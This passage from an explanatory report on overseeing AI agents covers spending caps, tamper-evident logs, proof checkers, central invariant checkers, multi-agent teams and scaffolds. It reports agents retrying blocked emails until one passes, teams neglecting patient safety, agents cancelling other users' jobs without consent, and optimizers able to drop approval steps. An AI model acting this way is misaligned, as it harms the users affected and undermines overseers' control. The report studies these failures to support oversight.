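| Required approval | Holds an action until an authorized person approves it | No such action runs without a recorded approval | Whether that person read what they approved |
| Tamper-evident log | Ties each entry to the one before it | An auditor can detect later changes | Whether the log includes everything that matters |

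These guarantees hold only if the code is correct and every relevant action passes through it. A spending cap on a company card, for example, limits only purchases made with that card.

The spending cap shows why the model's reasoning doesn't matter. Let $L$ be the limit and $s_t$ the total after $t$ payments. The code allows a new payment $a$ only if

$$s_t + a \le L.$$

The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. An allowed payment keeps it within the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged, so the total can never exceed $L$. Computer scientists call a property that always holds, like this one, an invariant. The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it would hold even if a random number generator chose the payments. Testing a model on a thousand prompts could only estimate how often it overspends.

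Logs need a different kind of protection, because someone may want to change them afterwards. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank logs on four levels. At the lowest, people can alter entries without anyone noticing. An append-only log prevents them from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log adds a short code $h_i$ to each entry $e_i$, calculated from that entry and the previous code:

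$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

The function $H$ is designed to make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same code. If someone edits an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's system. Checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is a weak reason to omit these steps.

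An unaltered log can still be useless to an auditor. If a company requires approval before an agent emails customer data but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any email broke the rule. Nian and colleagues also describe an agent whose first email is blocked and whose rewritten version a person approves. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got approval or just kept trying until an email got through. Blocking the first email may have prevented harm, but the auditor needs a record of both the block and the approval to check whether the company followed its policy.

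### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof checker applies the same idea to much harder work. Lean, one of the best known, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, with a program that checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in Lean over 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

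Nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. It needs no information about the model, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, but Fermat's Last Theorem takes only one line: no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2.

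Stating what a piece of software should do is usually harder. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing tests of this kind into formal statements for Claude to prove.

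The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

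The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs are about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But most servers use x86 processors, and a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't automatically apply to the x86 version of the same library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar end-to-end proof for one x86 program and notes that x86 is harder to model.

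The property could also be the wrong one, or only part of what users need. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules of how software should behave but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Robodebt is an extreme example, because proving that its code correctly divided every annual income by 26 would not have prevented any of the false debts.

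In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a similar point about TLA+, a language for specifying systems: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" A formula for "no more than one traffic light is ever green" is easy to write, but nobody has one for "this medical advice is sensible". The proofs for the 123 libraries also cover ordinary software, not the neural network that wrote them.

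### Two purchases and one budget

Limits that are correct for each agent can still fail when the agents act together. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of a system with a budget of \$100,000 and two agents. Agent A can spend \$45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend \$60,000 or nothing. Each has access only to its own data, so neither can take the other's purchase into account. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if both go ahead the total is

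$$45{,}000 + 60{,}000 = 105{,}000$$

dollars, which is \$5,000 too much. Both agents acted within their rules, but the rules were not semantically modular, since whether A's purchase was acceptable depended on what B did.

Sterling proposes that agents should only be able to suggest changes. A central "meta-agent" can read all the system's data and is the only component that can change it. Despite its name, it decides by running an ordinary checklist of invariants. If agent A's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent accepts it, bringing the total to \$45,000. Agent B's proposal would then bring the total to \$105,000, so the meta-agent refuses it and logs which invariant it would have broken. If B's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent refuses A's instead.

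Sterling proves that if the system starts within its limits, no sequence of proposals can take it outside them, even if a hallucinating model or an attacker wrote the proposals. Many agent frameworks instead use a language model to judge whether a change is acceptable, which guarantees nothing if the model is wrong.

The proof assumes that the invariants express the real policy and that the running code matches the mathematical description. Sterling admits that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of monitoring. The theorem also only rules out bad outcomes, so a system that never spent a dollar would satisfy it, as would one that made a trivial purchase and then had to refuse an urgent one.

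The meta-agent also needs accurate and current information. Sterling designed the system for billing drug tests under Arizona's Medicaid program, which pays for health care for people with low incomes. The program pays for up to three detailed tests in 90 days if the patient's last positive result was more than 90 days ago, but only one every seven days after a new positive result. In Sterling's example, David has a detailed test on March 23, which is negative. On March 26 a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The program won't pay for this test because the seven-day limit now applies and David had a detailed test three days earlier. A billing agent using David's old status would wrongly classify the test as covered. The meta-agent classifies it correctly only if it has received the screening result.

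### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a failure in which agents do their own parts of a job but neglect the safety of the result. They compared one coding agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders who all used the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one \$500.

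In the test set, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost would be at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars. The two goals were incompatible, and the researchers wanted to know which one the agents would sacrifice.

The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Each figure comes from around 30 runs per setup. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, while the other four models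 had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues favor diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, meaning that each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the model that marked the transcripts was told how each run had turned out. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

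Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these measures brought the teams' sepsis results back into the single agent's range. The specification alone helped a little, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they did no more testing.

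These remedies are instructions to models, so they make a good result more likely but don't guarantee it. Code could block the release of any program that caught fewer than 95% of the sepsis cases in a set of records kept for testing. That rule would work even if no agent took responsibility for safety. But someone would first have to decide that catching sepsis matters more than cost, which the instructions did not specify.

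In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested instructions and coded limits on a related problem, in which each agent serves a different user. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per setup.

In one group of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. A spending cap can't fix this, because it limits how much the agents spend but not what they spend it on. Larger teams also left a larger share of agents idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

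Agents using GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. A permission rule that lets each agent change only its own user's jobs could prevent this. The rule might also lower scores, because runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

The clearest evidence for a coded limit comes from scenarios in which agents placed a group order or booked a trip. One user had a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that completed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it placed the order before the message entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with different remedies and measured how often the final order met the request.

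| Remedy | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can complete the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Code blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving one agent control of the order made almost no difference, but the block on unread messages helped a lot. Many reruns still failed because the block guarantees only that the agent has read the messages, not that it does what they ask.

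Instructions worked better than the coordinator in a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With the coordinator instead of those instructions, the rate was 84.3%. So a coded limit isn't always the most effective remedy, though it is the only one that comes with a guarantee.

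### Whether simple guards are enough

Some researchers think assurance should rest mainly on guards simple enough for people to understand, with the learned component treated as untrusted. Alglave notes that aviation engineers have been cautious about complex systems such as multiprocessors and have put safety nets and checks around them. Sterling wants agents to do the hard work of proposing an action, because checking a proposal against a list is much easier.

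This works well when the software already holds the facts that the guard needs, such as an account balance or whether an agent has opened a message. Driving is harder. A car traveling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $b$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 meters per second, with braking of 5 meters per second squared, that is 40 meters. A guard could brake whenever an obstacle in the car's path was closer than this plus a safety margin. The formula is simple and the car can measure its own speed, but the guard also has to tell a rock from a plastic bag. Braking hard for every bag would be dangerous too. A rule against entering closed freeway lanes likewise depends on recognizing cones and signs, and nobody has managed to write reliable rules for that by hand. Waymo's own safety layer is based on AI.

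A guard that relies on learned perception can guarantee only that the car will stop if the perception is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning software proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 trips and the guard misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 trips. But if the planner and the guard use the same perception network, the path may be dangerous because the network missed a cyclist, in which case the guard will miss the cyclist too. In the worst case, the guard catches nothing and the rate stays at one in 1,000. A guard with its own sensors is therefore more useful than a simpler guard that uses the planner's perception.

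Medicine has both kinds of guard. In the pneumonia study, a few lines of code might have caught the two potentially unsafe recommendations if the patients' liver and kidney results were in the record as numbers. But if a doctor had mentioned kidney disease only in a written note, a language model would probably have had to find it. Similarly, a rule that every patient with sepsis must receive treatment needs a reliable way to recognize sepsis. Sterling acknowledges the same difficulty in computer security, where a human expert has to judge whether a reported vulnerability is real.

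A guard can also stop and hand the case to a person when it lacks reliable information. Alglave suggests this for passport renewals, where an application can wait for a clerk. It is much less useful for a driverless car on a freeway, which has to act within seconds and can cause a crash by stopping in its lane.

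## Whether scaffolds last as models improve

Overseers can use a scaffold only as long as developers keep it. Many of the parts that make an agent readable, such as named roles, fixed stages and written plans, are there because they helped an earlier model perform better. If Sutton's bitter lesson holds, developers will drop them once a newer model does equally well without them, even if an auditor relies on them. By the autumn of 2026, several teams had measured how much scaffolds still improve performance.

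### One long session against four scaffolds

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. An agent earned a medal if its final entry would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. The researchers changed the scaffold but kept the model the same, and gave every run 24 hours on one graphics processor.

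Their plain agent is a single long session in which the model can read and write files, run commands, start background jobs, register an entry and check how much time is left. If it stops early, it receives a short message to continue. The team then added common ways of coordinating several agents and ran each version on 14 contests of medium difficulty, using GLM 5.2.

| Setup | Medal rate | 95% interval | Plain agent's lead in points (95% interval) |
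|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% | – |
| Encouraged to delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% | 10.5 (−1.0 to 22.0) |
| Three agents in parallel | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% | 3.3 (−8.2 to 14.9) |
| Three parallel agents that broadcast messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% | 22.4 (10.8 to 33.7) |

None of the additions helped. Only broadcasting clearly did harm; the other two intervals in the last column include zero. Much of that harm came from submitting the wrong entry. Picking the best entry from each run would have given the broadcasting agents a medal rate of 53.0% and the plain agent 60.4%.

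The largest benefit came from simply letting the model run code and see the results, instead of asking it for a finished program in one reply. Being able to check the time also seems to help. On a larger set of 29 contests, removing both the time-checking and background-job tools cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, while removing only the job tools made no clear difference.

The team also compared the plain agent with four published scaffolds on 30 contests, using four models. The paper counts 17 pairs of scaffold and model, but four of those are the plain agent, which leaves 13 comparisons. The plain agent won significantly more medals in seven of them, and the other six showed no significant difference. With GLM 5.2, its medal rate was 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold.

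The exception was Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model. With it, a scaffold called MLEvolve, which searches through a tree of candidate programs, beat 43% of human entrants on average, while the plain agent beat 32%. Their medal rates, 22.2% and 17.8%, were too close to tell apart. This fits the idea that strong models have learned to do what a scaffold does for weak ones.

Brilliantov and colleagues designed the plain agent, so they may have tuned it better than the other scaffolds, although they fixed bugs in those and tried alternative settings. Kaggle contests also suit an agent working alone, because it can score its own attempts on data it holds back. The result may not carry over to jobs where a mistake takes months to show.

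The change makes the system harder to oversee. Anyone can read the rule in MLEvolve's code that picks which program to improve next. The plain agent, like most of the coding agents that Rombaut studied, leaves such choices to the model. To find out how the agent had searched, the team had to save versions of its code during the runs and have a language model label the techniques in each one.

### More code, same results

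Developers also keep adding to scaffolds when the additions don't help. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold, Qwen Code, with a single fixed model. Each release made two attempts at the same 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The releases fixed about 30% on average, with no statistically significant trend, and some of the earliest did best, at 39%. Meanwhile, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed per bug rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

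This result shows that a reader may learn little from a scaffold's code. One release came a day after its predecessor, fixed the same share of bugs and used 52% more tokens. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the increase to two changes in how the agent searches files and receives results, both of which had passed all of the project's automated tests. Because the model never changed, the result can't show whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models.

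The code also changes so fast that an auditor's approval of one version would be out of date within days. OpenCode, another coding scaffold, had 716 releases in 278 days, and most programs of this kind update themselves or prompt the user to update.

The choice of scaffold may matter less as models improve. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o fixed 23.2–38.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8–63.7% and Gemini 3 Pro fixed 74.2–76.2%. The gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from almost 16 points to 2. But the models ran in different sets of scaffolds, and a model that already fixes three-quarters of the bugs has less room to improve. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs without a report to guide them, the choice of model accounted for most of the variation.

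### Where scaffolds still help

Strong models can still benefit from scaffolds. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Even with GPT-5.6-sol, the newer of the two models tested, an agent with a scaffold made for these games scored higher than a general agent. The specialized scaffold sorted the agent's records by level and attempt, made the agent keep a written description of the game, and restarted the game after a loss, but it supplied no extra rules or solutions.

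The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart. When Rodionov had a short script make that decision instead of the model, the agent closed roughly 34–60% of the gap. The model had the information it needed but applied it less reliably than the script did. However, the scripted agent also used more tokens, so the experiments can't separate the effect of better procedures from that of more computation. Models may also have had far more training on coding sessions than on unfamiliar games, which would explain why the plain agent did so well on Kaggle.

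Some scaffolds might also last for theoretical reasons. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ask when a model can learn to do alone what it does inside a scaffold. Their example is finding whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to determine whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, queries the model about the streets leading out of each, and adds any new junctions until it reaches the destination or has no junctions left to check. With $N$ junctions, it needs at most $N^2$ queries.

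A model without the scaffold has to answer from the whole map. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers and may write some reasoning first. Gai, Block and Risteski prove that no such model can solve every map if its reasoning is limited to

$$T(n) = \lceil c \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

symbols, where $n$ is the length of the map's description and $c$ is any constant. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture, which amounts to saying that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't solve every route-finding problem.

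The limit on reasoning is very tight. A map with 1,000 junctions has a million possible streets, so with $c = 1$ the model could write only about 20 symbols. Current models write thousands, and a coding agent could write a route-finding program and run it. The team's experiments also suggest that stronger models need the scaffold less. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that made 85 calls to a small model got 43.6% of the answers right. The same model, trained on the scaffold's transcripts, leveled off near 36% without the scaffold, but a model a little over twice the size closed the gap. The theorem explains why a scaffold can add ability to a given model, but it gives no reason to expect the scaffold to remain useful with the next, larger model.

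Some structure may last longer because it saves money. In the Kaggle study, the plain agent sent its whole history to the model again at every step, so each run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model use. A rival scaffold called AiScientist, which splits the work into shorter sessions, cost about $2. Renting the graphics processor cost at least $24 either way, but the saving in model use would matter more for an agent that only reads and writes text.

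### Readable code that no person designed

Language models can now write scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds to help weaker ones answer questions about what characters in a story believe. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, mainly by moving work from the model into ordinary code. The stronger of the two models being helped gained less. Part of the improvement came from a shortcut the strong models found, which was to answer one of the four sets of questions with fixed rules.

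*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a scaffold containing no strategy. When the agent fails some tasks, an optimizing model uses a record of which functions ran to rewrite those functions. The edits stay only if they fix enough of the failures and don't lower the success rate on a separate set of tasks. The finished scaffolds made 76–92% fewer calls to the model than an ordinary agent that chooses its own tools.

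The result is easier to inspect in one way, because code now makes decisions that a network used to make. But no designer can explain why the code is written the way it is. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the optimizing model attaches a justification to each edit it proposes, much as MYCIN's developers stored one with each rule. That justification may not reflect why the model proposed the edit. The failed runs that led to the edit are better evidence, because an engineer can undo the edit and run the tasks again.

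Readable parts may also depend on one another in ways that the code doesn't show. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defined standard interfaces so that researchers could swap an agent's memory or reasoning method without rewriting the rest. In a simulated delivery job, one kind of memory raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 with one reasoning method but helped much less consistently with another. As with MYCIN's rules, each part could be changed separately, but its effect depended on other parts.

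The larger problem is that the optimizer's acceptance test in Li and colleagues' method measures task success, so an edit that skipped an approval step would pass if the agent still finished its work. The optimizer can't change the tools themselves, so a company that lets a model rewrite its scaffold should put permission checks inside the tools.

### Structure for performance and structure for oversight

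The evidence that scaffolds are becoming unnecessary concerns structure that developers add to raise performance, such as search trees, teams of agents and prescribed stages. Permissions, spending caps and logs are there to limit or record what a system does, so a finding that they don't improve performance is no reason to remove them.

The plain Kaggle agent also had some of these controls. It could run only commands from a short list, and a separate program stopped any command that was about to use up the computer's memory. The researchers added that program because their computing provider would otherwise have shut down the whole job, and the provider's rule would have been the same for a stronger model.

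Competition can still lead developers to remove controls that slow an agent down. In the Kaggle study, automatic messages telling the agent how much of its time had passed cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%, perhaps by distracting it. Requests from a human supervisor might have a similar effect. A log that the model never sees can't distract it, so logs are probably the easiest control to keep. Tightening security doesn't necessarily hurt performance either. In Qwen Code, releases with a larger share of fixes among their security changes tended to use fewer tokens, though the correlation is weak and comes from one scaffold.

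Occasionally the same piece of structure improves performance and makes oversight easier. Rodionov found that telling the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure raised its average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. A person could use those pauses to step in, although in the experiment a script answered every report with a reminder to keep working toward the goal. Developers may keep such pauses because they improve results, but someone still has to pay a person to read the reports.

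A control that doesn't benefit the developer needs outside support. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. A buyer can ask for the same in a contract, and a company liable for an agent's mistakes has its own reason to keep records.

Such requirements work less well for structure that was added to help the model think. A regulator could require a diagnostic system to keep a panel of simulated doctors like Microsoft's. If a later model could reach its diagnosis without the panel, the developer might still generate the panel's debate to satisfy the rule, and clinicians would be reading text that had no influence on the diagnosis. Limits on actions don't have this weakness, and someone other than the agent's developer may enforce them. For example, a bank can enforce a spending cap on its own computers, whatever scaffold its customer's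 agent uses.
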